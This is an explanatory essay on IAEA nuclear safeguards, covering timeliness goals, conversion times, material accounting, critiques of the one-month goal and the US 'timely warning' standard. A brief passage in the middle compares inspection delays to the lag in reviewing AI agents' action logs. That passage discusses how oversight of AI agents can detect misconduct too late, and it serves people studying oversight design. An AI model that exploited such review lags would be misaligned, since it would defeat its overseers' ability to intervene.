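# Timeliness Goals in Nuclear Safeguards and When After-the-Fact Detection Is Enough

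## Nuclear safeguards and the question of timely detection

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states use nuclear material only as their agreements with the agency allow. Most of its inspectors' work resembles a financial audit. The state and its plant operators keep books on uranium and plutonium, and the inspectors compare the books with the material in storage. An audit finds a loss only after it has happened, so the IAEA has to decide how quickly its inspectors need to detect that a state has taken material. It has set timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting the sudden removal of a given type of material.

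### What states accept

The legal basis for most of this work is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet that definition, and all other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III they undertake to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful nuclear activities. Article IV leaves every party free to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty lets a non-nuclear-weapon state own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as long as it declares the material and lets inspectors check it. A state in full compliance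 may therefore hold material only a few processing steps away from a weapon.

Each non-nuclear-weapon state concludes its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025. The five nuclear-weapon states also accept safeguards, but only at facilities the IAEA selects from a list each state offers.

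Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 states that the objective of safeguards is the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and the deterrence of such diversion "by the risk of early detection". The drafters put no figure on either "timely" or "significant", and neither notion is among the nineteen terms defined at the end of the document. The IAEA set the figures later, while applying the agreements.

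Specialists have disagreed ever since about how much timeliness should matter. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described a wide range of views on how to define timeliness, how much of it safeguards need, and whether effort spent on speed would be better spent on detecting smaller losses. It also noted that many member states had come to care more about assurance that nobody was diverting material than about deterrence. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* reported that some critics thought the attention to timely detection and deterrence diminished the basic undertaking in paragraph 1, by which the state accepts safeguards. Even a late audit, if clean, gives a government some assurance about its neighbour, but a government that wants a warning needs it in time to act. Larrimore (2012), in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, took the need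 for warning seriously, proposing that the IAEA keep timely detection as it moved to planning inspections around a state's nuclear activities as a whole, and extend it to undeclared activities.

### How inspectors check declared material

The IAEA relies first on accountancy. A state divides its nuclear plants into "material balance areas", zones for which the operator can measure every transfer in and out. For each zone, the operator records all receipts, shipments and losses, and the state must keep the records for at least five years. The state also reports each inventory change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. A state can therefore report a shipment made on the first day of a month about two months later and still comply. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's own records, then check those records against the material itself by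 counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for chemical analysis.

From time to time, typically once a year, the operator stops and takes a physical inventory, a measured stocktaking of everything in the zone. The IAEA's inspectors verify it, and the result closes the account for the period. The difference between the books and the stocktaking is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

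MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

If a store begins the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, the books show 110 kg. If a stocktaking finds 109 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg. For items that an inspector can count, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result means that something is wrong, even if it is only a clerical mistake.

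Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases are harder to audit. Every measurement carries some error, and material clings to pipes and filters, so a gap in the accounts is normal. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the uncertainty it expects when different kinds of plant close their accounts. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, the figure is 1 per cent (one standard deviation). If such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, the uncertainty is 8 kg, the amount the IAEA thinks might be enough for a nuclear explosive. Inspectors at a plant of this size therefore cannot rely on the accounts alone to detect a theft.

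A yearly stocktaking would also leave long gaps, which the IAEA fills in two ways. Inspectors return between stocktakings for interim verifications, usually for timely detection, and they leave cameras and seals behind. The cameras record what happens near the material. The seals join the moving parts of a container or door, so that nobody can get at the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. The IAEA calls the aim "continuity of knowledge". If the seal is intact and the camera shows nothing suspicious, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again.

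A seal offers little physical resistance, but breaking it leaves a trace that inspectors can look for. Passive seals contain no electronics, so inspectors have to examine them on the spot or send them to a laboratory. In June 2026, when Iran's key nuclear sites were off-limits to inspectors, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the first goal of any visit would be to see whether the seals there were intact and whether any material was missing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. If someone had cut one of those seals months earlier, the IAEA could not have learned of it from the seal while inspectors were shut out. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening, and the IAEA can read some of them remotely where the state consents. With either type, a broken seal does not prove that material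 is missing, because people also break seals by accident or in emergencies, so inspectors still have to measure what is left.

### What counts as diversion

A state diverts nuclear material when it removes the material from declared peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. Because paragraph 28 includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to find out what a state did with the material or show that it went into a bomb, as an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* explained. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that its undertakings permit, such as fuel for naval reactors. This is not diversion, but the state has to inform the IAEA and agree on an arrangement with it.

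The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount of nuclear material in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts repeatedly until they add up to a large amount over one accounting period. Repeated small removals may show up in the material balance when the operator closes the accounts. Timeliness goals concern abrupt diversion, which interim verification is better at catching because the annual balance might come many months after the removal.

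A state that diverts material will presumably try to hide the diversion. The glossary lists several methods: falsified records, interference with cameras or seals, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant in the country for the length of an inspection. Borrowing would defeat an inspector who visited the plants one at a time with ample notice, even if every count was correct.

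How quickly a diversion needs to be detected depends on the material. Direct-use material is plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, which a state can use in a weapon without enriching it further or converting it into another material in a reactor. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, compared with about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. The IAEA excludes plutonium that contains 80 per cent or more plutonium-238. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel counts as direct-use material, but a state would first have to separate it from intensely radioactive waste, so the IAEA treats irradiated and unirradiated direct-use material as separate categories. All other nuclear material is indirect-use, chiefly natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium, and thorium.

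To decide how much is a lot, the IAEA uses the significant quantity: the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The current values are these:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
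| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

For uranium, the figures refer only to the uranium-235 in the material, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment, or 125 kg at 20 per cent. In the lower category, 75 kg is contained in nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium at 4 per cent, and for natural uranium the IAEA uses a round 10 tonnes. A significant quantity includes an allowance for material that a state would unavoidably lose during conversion and machining, so it is not the same as a critical mass, the least amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

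The significant quantity sets how much diverted material an inspector should be able to detect, and the timeliness goal sets how soon. For one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, the goal is one month, as the IAEA (2025) noted in a report on Iran. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn the unirradiated material into weapon parts in less time than that.

### Revealing a diversion and stopping it

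Safeguards do not physically stop a diversion. The state that might take the material controls the plant and its guards, and inspectors have no means of preventing its removal. In an information circular on its safeguards, the IAEA described itself as an "objective international auditor" and safeguards as a "warning system". Under INFCIRC/153, when inspectors cannot confirm that material is still in peaceful use, the Board of Governors, a body of member states, decides what to do next. The Board can call on the state to take urgent steps, and it can report the case to the United Nations Security Council. These steps come after the material has gone. Unless fear of discovery deters the state beforehand, the value of safeguards depends on when they reveal the diversion. Other governments have some time to act if the diversion is discovered while the state is still processing the material, but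 discovery after the weapon exists is too late to prevent it.

The same difficulty arises outside nuclear safeguards, in the many organisations that let people act first and review the records later. A complete record shows what happened, but whether it also protects anyone depends on how soon someone reads it compared with how long the harm takes to become final. Suppose an inspector reads a plant's error-free ledger and discovers that 8 kg of plutonium left the building one night eleven months ago. The ledger is excellent evidence, but it has prevented nothing. Had the inspector read the same page the next morning, most of the work of making a weapon would still have remained, and governments might have interrupted it. Better bookkeeping would not have helped, because the ledger was already accurate.

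The detection lag is the time between a forbidden act and the moment someone able to respond learns of it. If a camera films a removal at midnight, the lag lasts until the footage reaches such a person. A prior check is a control that an act must pass before it takes effect, unlike a review of records afterwards. Safeguards include a limited form of prior check. At some facilities, an automated system compares the operator's declarations with readings from the IAEA's instruments and notifies the operator when the two match, so that an irreversible step, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel, may go ahead.

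An AI-run organisation faces the same choice between checking beforehand and reviewing afterwards. In such an organisation, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) do most of the work, and people direct or review it. The equivalent of the plant ledger is the action log, a stored record of what an AI agent did, with times and inputs. If the people in charge read the log once a week and have no other source of warning, the detection lag can be a week or more, however complete the log is.

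## How conversion times set the inspection interval

The IAEA derives its timeliness goals from conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts. This time depends mainly on the starting material. Plutonium metal needs little more than casting and machining, whereas natural uranium needs months of processing first.

### What conversion time covers

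In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines conversion time as the time a state needs to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material from storage to the workshop, assemble the weapon or take any later steps.

In estimating conversion times, the IAEA also assumes that the state has, in effect, finished everything it can do without the nuclear material. All the conversion and manufacturing plants are assumed to exist, and engineers are assumed to have tested the processes (for example, by making dummy parts from a substitute material) and to have built and tested the weapon's non-nuclear parts. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA added the assumption that the diversion is part of a plan to make at least one weapon with as little risk as possible of discovery before one is finished.

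These assumptions shorten the estimate. A state that still had to build a plant would need more time, perhaps months more, and even a fully prepared state would have to move the material and assemble the device. Conversion time is therefore closer to the minimum a state could need than to what a typical state would need.

### The goals beside the conversion times

The table shows the conversion times beside the timeliness goals that the IAEA listed in 2001. Mixed-oxide fuel is reactor fuel made from plutonium and uranium, and irradiated fuel has been inside a running reactor.

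| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, fresh mixed-oxide fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

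The timeliness goals match the conversion times only in order of magnitude, and none is shorter than the corresponding conversion time. For irradiated fuel and indirect-use material, the goal equals the top of the conversion time range. For unirradiated direct-use material, the one-month goal is at least three times the estimate for metal and more than a week longer than the slowest estimate for compounds and scrap. Meeting a goal therefore doesn't guarantee that a diversion is detected before a state could finish converting the material. Roberts, in an essay on whether safeguards could cope with a growth in nuclear power, nevertheless described the goals as resting on calculations of whether the IAEA can detect a diversion within the minimum time needed to make a bomb.

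Suppose inspectors verify a store of plutonium metal on 1 March and plan to return on 1 April. On 2 March the state removes 8 kg and immediately starts making bomb parts, which are ready between 9 and 12 March. When the inspectors discover the loss on 1 April, the state has had the parts for 20 to 23 days, but the inspectors have still met their timeliness goal because only 30 days have passed since the removal. If the state takes plutonium oxide instead, it finishes between 9 and 23 March, also before the inspectors return. With spent fuel and visits on 1 March and 1 June, the state finishes between early April and 2 June, so the inspectors arrive in time only if conversion takes almost the full three months.

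The date in this example is the worst for the inspectors. If the state took the metal on 28 March, they would discover the loss four days later, before the work was finished. But the state chooses the date, and a government that had prepared for years would presumably pick 2 March. The lag could also be shorter if the IAEA could remotely read a camera or an electronic seal at the store.

### Provisional numbers from 1977

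The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a body of technical experts that advises the IAEA, had the task of putting figures on "timely" and "significant". According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group worked on the problem for several years and settled on four quantities that needed numbers: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards, describing them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging how well they had gone. The IAEA accepted them as guidelines rather than requirements.

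In a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) acknowledged that nobody could deduce the numbers from physics and that choosing them required policy judgement. It expected to use them only until it had developed better ones.

The advisory group tied detection time loosely to conversion time. On its advice, the IAEA set detection times of the same order of magnitude as the conversion times, and a footnote in the booklet defined "order of magnitude" as a factor of one to three. For metal, which takes seven to ten days to convert, the rule allows detection times from a week to a month. A one-month goal just fits if the state takes the full ten days, but it is more than four times the conversion time if the state needs only seven.

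In 1983 the IAEA aimed to detect diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks. By 2001 the goal was one month. The estimated conversion time for metal, the material a state could use fastest, was still seven to ten days, so the goal had moved further from it.

In the same booklet, the IAEA explained why the goal is not simply seven days. For a full stocktaking, the operator has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert whatever is inside into a form that people can measure accurately. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, this often takes more than seven to ten days, so a plant that did it every seven to ten days would never produce anything. The IAEA thought four shutdowns a year was the practical maximum, and most operators would be reluctant to accept more than one or two.

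One stocktaking a year was enough for natural and low-enriched uranium, but other material needed more frequent checks. For spent fuel, the IAEA put cameras over the storage ponds, and inspectors could meet the three-month goal by reviewing the film every two to three months. At plants that process plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspectors took frequent partial inventories while the plant was running, and at some of the larger plants they were present all the time. The IAEA also required that each plant's target be achievable with reasonable effort by the agency's staff and the operator. The inspection interval therefore depends on how much inspection a plant can tolerate as well as how quickly the material could be made into a bomb.

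### Two meanings of detection time

The meaning of "detection time" has since changed. In 2001 the IAEA defined it as the maximum time that may elapse between a diversion and its detection by inspectors, and said it should correspond roughly to the conversion time. This definition set a limit on the IAEA's own performance.

In 2022 the IAEA redefined detection time as the estimated time available to detect a step in an acquisition path. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain a significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. For example, a state might take spent fuel from a declared reactor, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared facility and convert it to metal at a hidden site. The detection time for the first step could then run from the removal of the fuel until the metal is ready.

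A figure of one month would therefore mean something different in each edition. The older definition allows inspectors up to a month, while the newer one means the state would need about a month to finish, so inspectors who take that long are too late to interrupt it. The newer definition describes the threat and is more useful for planning because it also applies to steps other than diversion, such as secret reprocessing. However, it does not set aside any of the available time for governments to respond.

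The 2001 edition had an entry for timeliness goals that gave the three figures. The 2022 edition has no such entry among its safeguards concepts, although it still describes the IAEA using conversion time to work out what timely detection requires under the Safeguards Criteria. Those criteria, the IAEA's standard set of verification activities for each type of facility, contain the figures. The figures were still one month, three months and one year in 2014, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*, and the IAEA was still citing the one-month figure for Iran's highly enriched uranium in 2025.

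### Longer goals where the IAEA has found no hidden activity

The goals in the table do not apply everywhere. In 2001 the IAEA allowed longer ones in a state that had an additional protocol in force, if the IAEA had also concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. An additional protocol is an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places than INFCIRC/153 does.

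The conversion time of seven to ten days for metal assumes that a secret workshop is ready. If the IAEA has good grounds to think that none exists, it can expect that the state would first have to build one or openly take over a declared plant, and either would take time and might attract attention. Inspectors could then visit less often and still arrive before the state had finished converting the metal.

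When the IAEA finds that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, it now calls this the "broader conclusion." It first reached one for a state in 1999, and it has to reconfirm each one every year. States with a broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, in which the IAEA combines its powers under both agreements and may do less at some declared plants. By 2014 it was applying integrated safeguards in 53 states. Sokolski directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American group critical of the IAEA's standards. According to his slides, *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, integrated safeguards cut routine inspections of light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, from four a year to one. Inspections were then no longer frequent enough to fit the three-month goal for spent fuel.

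The weakness of the longer goal is that it relies on the IAEA's broader conclusion, which the agency draws when a full evaluation finds no indication of hidden nuclear work. Such an evaluation can't establish that there is none. If inspectors have missed a small reprocessing plant, the original assumptions were right, and the longer goal gives the state extra time.

Integrated safeguards grew into what the IAEA has called the state-level concept since 2004. Under the Safeguards Criteria, the type of plant and the material in it determine how often inspectors visit, and the IAEA assumes that any state might have the means to convert diverted material. Under the state-level concept, it looks at a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. Its analysts map the plausible acquisition paths, set a technical objective for each step, such as detecting the removal of spent fuel, and rank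 the objectives. Inspectors then spend more effort on a path if the state has the technical means to follow it, or if the material on it is close to weapon-usable. One example of a target that the IAEA gave in 2022 is the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity "within a period of time", which it can set state by state.

How much this changed depended on the state's agreements. For states without a broader conclusion, the IAEA planned in 2014 to write individual approaches but to keep basing its work at declared plants mainly on the Safeguards Criteria, so the old intervals still mattered there. For the 53 states already under integrated safeguards, it planned to revise the existing approaches and expected further savings. It presented all of this as adjusting the frequency and intensity of existing measures, with no new rights or duties on either side.

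The IAEA also came to rely less on fixed inspection dates. At the end of 2013 it had 278 cameras and radiation monitors sending data from 123 facilities. It used short-notice inspections at 46 facilities and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50. A state that does not know when inspectors will come cannot safely plan to remove metal the day after a visit.

Outsiders now find it harder to tell how well the IAEA meets its timeliness goals. In *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explained how the agency used to score them. A facility fully attained the goal if inspectors did all the required checks and resolved any anomalies within set limits. It partially attained the goal if, among other conditions, inspectors did the required checks in more than 70 per cent of the intervals. On a monthly schedule,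 inspectors could miss three months in a year and still meet this condition. In 2000 the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals for direct-use material at 85 per cent of the facilities that held any, and partially met them at another 7 per cent.

Those scores measure whether inspectors kept to their schedule, not whether they would have caught a diversion in time. Still, member states could check them. Heinonen found that the 2010 report no longer separated timeliness from quantity, and that the 2015 report gave no figures for goal attainment. According to him, the IAEA's internal guidelines for integrated safeguards still required minimum timeliness goals, but the IAEA had stopped reporting the results.

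### Cochran's case against the one-month goal

Cochran accepted the IAEA's conversion time for metal and found it "puzzling" that the goal was so much longer. He tested the seven-to-ten-day estimate against Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Oak Ridge sent the uranium in batches of a few kilograms to Los Alamos, in New Mexico, which made the parts. Cochran estimated that Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kg by 14 July, only 3 kg more than the bomb contained, so allowing for losses, it had probably not produced enough before that date. Shipments took about two days, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on the morning of 26 July. He estimated that Los Alamos had nine days or less to make them.

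The comparison is close to the IAEA's assumptions, since Los Alamos had assembled and tested the non-nuclear components before the last uranium arrived. The job was harder in one respect, because Little Boy used more than one significant quantity, whereas an implosion weapon made from 25 kg would need only one or two uranium parts. But Cochran inferred the nine days from production and shipping dates, and that period covers only the last parts. Los Alamos had been receiving uranium for about a year and could have made the other parts earlier. A state that took all its metal at once would have to do all the work afterwards. The episode makes seven to ten days credible for a well-prepared state but does not prove it.

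The same dates allow a rough check on the steps that conversion time leaves out. The parts reached Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bomber took off, on 28 July, and the United States used the bomb nine days later. About three weeks passed between the arrival of the last uranium at Los Alamos and the explosion, including transport and assembly. This was a wartime programme with crews and aircraft waiting, but the sequence took less than the month the IAEA allows for detection alone.

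For the other materials, Cochran mostly disputed the conversion times. He thought three weeks was too long for compounds, because turning a few significant quantities into metal would add only days. For irradiated fuel he accepted one to three months, except where a state already operates a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Such a state could take plutonium that the plant had already separated, and would then be as close to a weapon as a state holding an unirradiated compound. A state without a plant would have to build one, and Cochran cited an Oak Ridge study's estimate of four to six months from the start of construction to operation. If the state built the plant in secret before diverting any fuel, construction would not add to the time between diversion and a weapon.

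Cochran made a similar argument about low-enriched uranium. Starting from reactor fuel at 4 per cent enrichment instead of natural uranium can cut the enrichment work for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium by more than 80 per cent. He also quoted an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium might cover about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Inspectors could easily miss a building of that size. If such a plant were already running, conversion might take weeks, while the timeliness goal is one year.

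Cochran recommended setting each goal at the lower end of the corrected conversion time, or about a week for metal. He thought this would still leave governments too little time to act, so he also proposed that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or run enrichment plants or reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger. The NPT lets those states do all of these things under safeguards, so his proposal goes far beyond changing inspection intervals. Sokolski's slides repeat the argument and describe timely detection of metal and fresh mixed-oxide fuel as impossible. They add little independent support because they use estimates that his organisation commissioned from Cochran.

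### Worst cases and the price of frequent visits

One reply is that the IAEA's assumptions describe a worst case. Few states have a secret workshop, tested processes and finished non-nuclear parts, and a state missing any of these would take longer to convert the material. The IAEA also argued in 1983 that abrupt diversion was less likely than slow diversion. A state that took several significant quantities at once would know that the next stocktaking would reveal the loss, and if it wanted its material out of safeguards, it could legally leave the NPT on three months' notice.

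This is only partly convincing against a determined state. Three months' notice is a long public warning, so a government that wanted to finish unobserved would have reason to prefer a sudden removal. If the parts are ready within ten days, the prospect of discovery on day 30 may not deter it much. Most of the preparation would also leave no trace in the nuclear accounts, because dummy parts made from a substitute metal contain no nuclear material to account for. The IAEA expected more countries to become able to carry out an abrupt diversion, and thought that continuous inspection, by people or instruments, might become necessary.

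Another reply, from Bragin, Carlson and colleagues at Australia's safeguards office, is that nobody meant the goals to be applied mechanically and that their designers expected better goals to replace them. This fits the record of 1977 and 1983, and it is a reason not to treat one month as a promise that a diversion will be detected within that time. It is a weaker defence of the figure itself, because the IAEA was still using one month in 2025, long after it should have had time to develop a replacement.

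Cost is the strongest practical argument against more frequent inspections. Bragin and colleagues reported that in 1997 the IAEA spent two and a half times as much, in direct costs, on interim inspections as on verifying physical inventories. Some of those interim inspections served other purposes, but timeliness was already expensive at the existing intervals. Figures from Heinonen and Cochran give a rough idea of how many inspections weekly visits would require. In 2000 the IAEA evaluated 58 facilities that held unirradiated direct-use material. Visiting each of them every week would take about 3,000 inspections a year, whereas the IAEA carried out 2,363 inspections of all kinds worldwide in 2003. Cochran noted that limited resources and resistance from member states already kept inspection frequencies below the goals.

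Bragin and colleagues concluded that the IAEA should base its inspection frequency on more than timeliness. With remote monitoring, a signal from the plant could prompt a visit instead of a fixed schedule. The IAEA could visit plants less often if they have small stocks, modest flows or material in countable items, and spend the money saved on looking for misuse of declared plants. The efficiency argument is sound, but the approach depends on the remote equipment working, the state allowing the IAEA to receive the data, and someone looking at the data within days.

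Sokolski also wants near-real-time surveillance, but only for activities that he thinks inspectors can effectively safeguard. For the rest, including stocks of separated plutonium, he recommends physical security similar to that at military sites. This could make theft by outsiders much harder, but it would do little against diversion by a state, because the state controls the guards.

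## Response time and the "timely warning" standard

Inspectors can detect a diversion before the state has finished its bomb parts and still be too late, because other governments then have to act. Response time is the time from detection until action stops or reverses the harm, including the time officials spend checking the evidence and deciding what to do. Suppose a state removes plutonium oxide and needs three weeks to turn it into metal parts. If inspectors discover the loss on day 14, governments have one week, plus whatever time the state needs for assembly, to confirm the finding, agree on a measure and make it work. In three well-documented cases, the IAEA's Board took between seven weeks and three and a half years just to decide to report the matter to the Security Council.

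### From an anomaly to the Security Council

The formal procedure is short. Under the IAEA's 1957 statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the non-compliance at once and reports the case to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's membership. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force.

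Findlay (2015) reconstructed the IAEA's cases in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* and found many more steps in practice. An inspector who finds something odd first raises it with the plant operator or a state official on the spot. If that doesn't settle it, the inspector briefs a section head in Vienna, who informs the division director and the head of the safeguards department. The department may write to the state, ask for documents or request another visit. The director general receives a monthly list of open discrepancies, and may call in the state's ambassador or write to a minister before telling the Board. The Board holds four regular meetings a year, though it can call extra ones, and it prefers consensus to a vote. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board must also give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

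Most of these steps have good reasons. Most entries on the monthly list are minor and come from things like broken equipment. A false accusation would harm both the state and the IAEA's credibility. The IAEA could shorten the procedure, but only by accusing more states on weaker evidence.

The dates below come from Findlay's case histories.

| Step | Romania | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
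| First concrete sign | April 1992 | Mid-1992 | August 2002 |
| First report to the Board | June 1992 | June 1992 | June 2003 (written) |
| Board finds non-compliance | June 1992 | April 1993 | September 2005 |
| Board decides to report to the Security Council | June 1992 | April 1993 | February 2006 |
| First UN sanctions | None | October 2006 | December 2006 |

Romania was as easy as such a case can be. A new government discovered that the previous regime had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and it invited the inspectors in. Nobody disputed the facts, and the amount was one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. The Board dealt with the matter about seven weeks after the invitation. It had no reason to hurry and could have acted faster, but seven weeks is more than twice the IAEA's longest estimate for converting plutonium oxide.

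In Iran's case, governments disagreed about the facts and the remedy. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly accused the government of building secret nuclear plants. The IAEA expected to visit that October, but Iran put the visit off until late February 2003. The Board took 27 months after the first written report to find Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. Part of this delay was a form of response, since Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and twice obtained a promise to suspend enrichment. Both agreements had collapsed by the end of 2005.

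Lawyers disagree about whether the Board was entitled to wait. Ford (2012), a former US nonproliferation envoy, argued in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* that the Board violated the statute for some two years, because under the statute it "shall" report non-compliance. Under INFCIRC/153, by contrast, it only "may" do so. The IAEA's own lawyers concluded that the director general could choose whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board, and whether to use that word. Findlay also favoured flexibility, arguing that no definition would settle the ambiguous cases. Ford's reading would have brought Iran before the Council much sooner, but it would not have made the Council act. North Korea's case reached the Council within days of the Board's vote, yet sanctions did not follow for another 13 years.

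### The American test of timely warning

The United States wrote response time into law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Many countries run reactors on American-origin fuel and usually need American consent to reprocess the spent fuel or move the resulting plutonium. The Act's conditions for that consent, now in the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* section, apply to reprocessing in plants that were not already handling power-reactor fuel in March 1978, and to sending more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The secretaries of energy and state must both judge that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In making that judgment, they must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion "well in advance of the time" at which the state could make an explosive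 device. For older reprocessing plants, the secretary of energy only has to try to ensure comparable conditions.

The "timely warning" standard is stricter than the IAEA's timely detection goal. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, noted that the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within the conversion time, whereas American officials must know of one well before a weapon could exist. For unirradiated direct-use material, the gap is wider than he suggested, because the IAEA's goal exceeds the conversion time.

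Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, who was one of the Act's main sponsors, put the standard into arithmetic. His formula appears in GAO's *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress:

warning time = conversion time − detection time

Warning is timely when warning time is greater than reaction time.

Weiss's detection time is normally the detection lag, although he let it end earlier if intelligence predicted the diversion. His reaction time is the response time, which he limited to the time needed to organize an effective diplomatic response. He counted conversion time up to a finished explosive device, so his figure is somewhat longer than the IAEA's.

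If conversion takes 21 days and the lag is 5 days, governments have 16 days of warning, which is too little for a response that takes 50 days. With a 30-day lag, the warning time is −9 days, so the news arrives nine days after the device is ready. For spent fuel that takes 90 days to convert, a 5-day lag leaves 85 days of warning, which is enough for the same 50-day response.

In 1977, the House committee that drafted the provision wanted warning times roughly as long as those for spent low-enriched fuel in verified storage in a country with no reprocessing plant. It told officials to assume that the state had already done its weapons research, design and fabrication work, the same assumption the IAEA makes when it estimates conversion times. The committee also thought that existing reprocessing methods could not reliably give more than "a few days or weeks" of warning.

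### Whether political trust can count as warning

The dispute over the standard came to a head when the Reagan administration approved shipments of plutonium to Switzerland and Japan. The plutonium came from spent fuel that France had reprocessed. The secretary of energy's two reports to Congress cited the countries' "non-proliferation credentials" in nearly identical words. They offered little on timely warning beyond the belief that effective IAEA safeguards applied at the plants. Glenn objected that the administration had replaced a technical assessment with political considerations and asked the GAO for an opinion.

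The GAO found that the parties agreed that conversion time was a technical matter and that reaction time depended on politics, such as how much influence Washington had over the country involved. They disagreed about whether detection time always starts with a diversion.

The administration's best argument was that the United States may learn of a plan before any material is moved. An allied government with a free press and many American contacts would find it hard to prepare a bomb unnoticed. If intelligence revealed the plan 60 days before the removal, detection time would be −60 days, and a 21-day conversion would leave 81 days of warning. The bill's history supported this reading. Congress deleted the House version's requirement of "reliable detection of any diversion", which assumed that the diversion had already happened. It also added a clause stating that the section was not meant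 to prohibit reprocessing "permanently or unconditionally", which would be hard to reconcile with a strict technical test that ordinary reprocessing could never pass.

Those who wanted a technical test had two good replies. Greenberg argued that the Act already requires officials to judge the overall risk of proliferation, including a country's alliances and political stability. If the same considerations also decide whether warning is timely, the separate requirement adds nothing, and courts avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. The other reply comes from the Senate committees' report, under which officials could approve a request even without timely warning if a strong combination of other factors made up for it. An administration could therefore admit that warning would be short and approve the shipment because it trusted Japan, without counting trust as a form of warning.

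In January 1988 the GAO concluded that the administration could lawfully consider political factors, but only so far as they changed the time between the United States first learning of a diversion, or of a plan for one, and the completion of a device. Officials still had to assess how fast the country could convert the material. The reports on Switzerland and Japan contained no such assessment, so they fell short of what Congress had intended.

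This position answers the redundancy objection in principle, because an alliance counts only if it would give earlier warning. It is hard to enforce, since an official can claim that almost any friendly country's plans would leak. The technical side also has the better argument about risk. The House committee worried that "a sudden political shock" could push a state to acquire weapons, and such a shock could also remove the openness on which early warning depended, while conversion time would hardly change.

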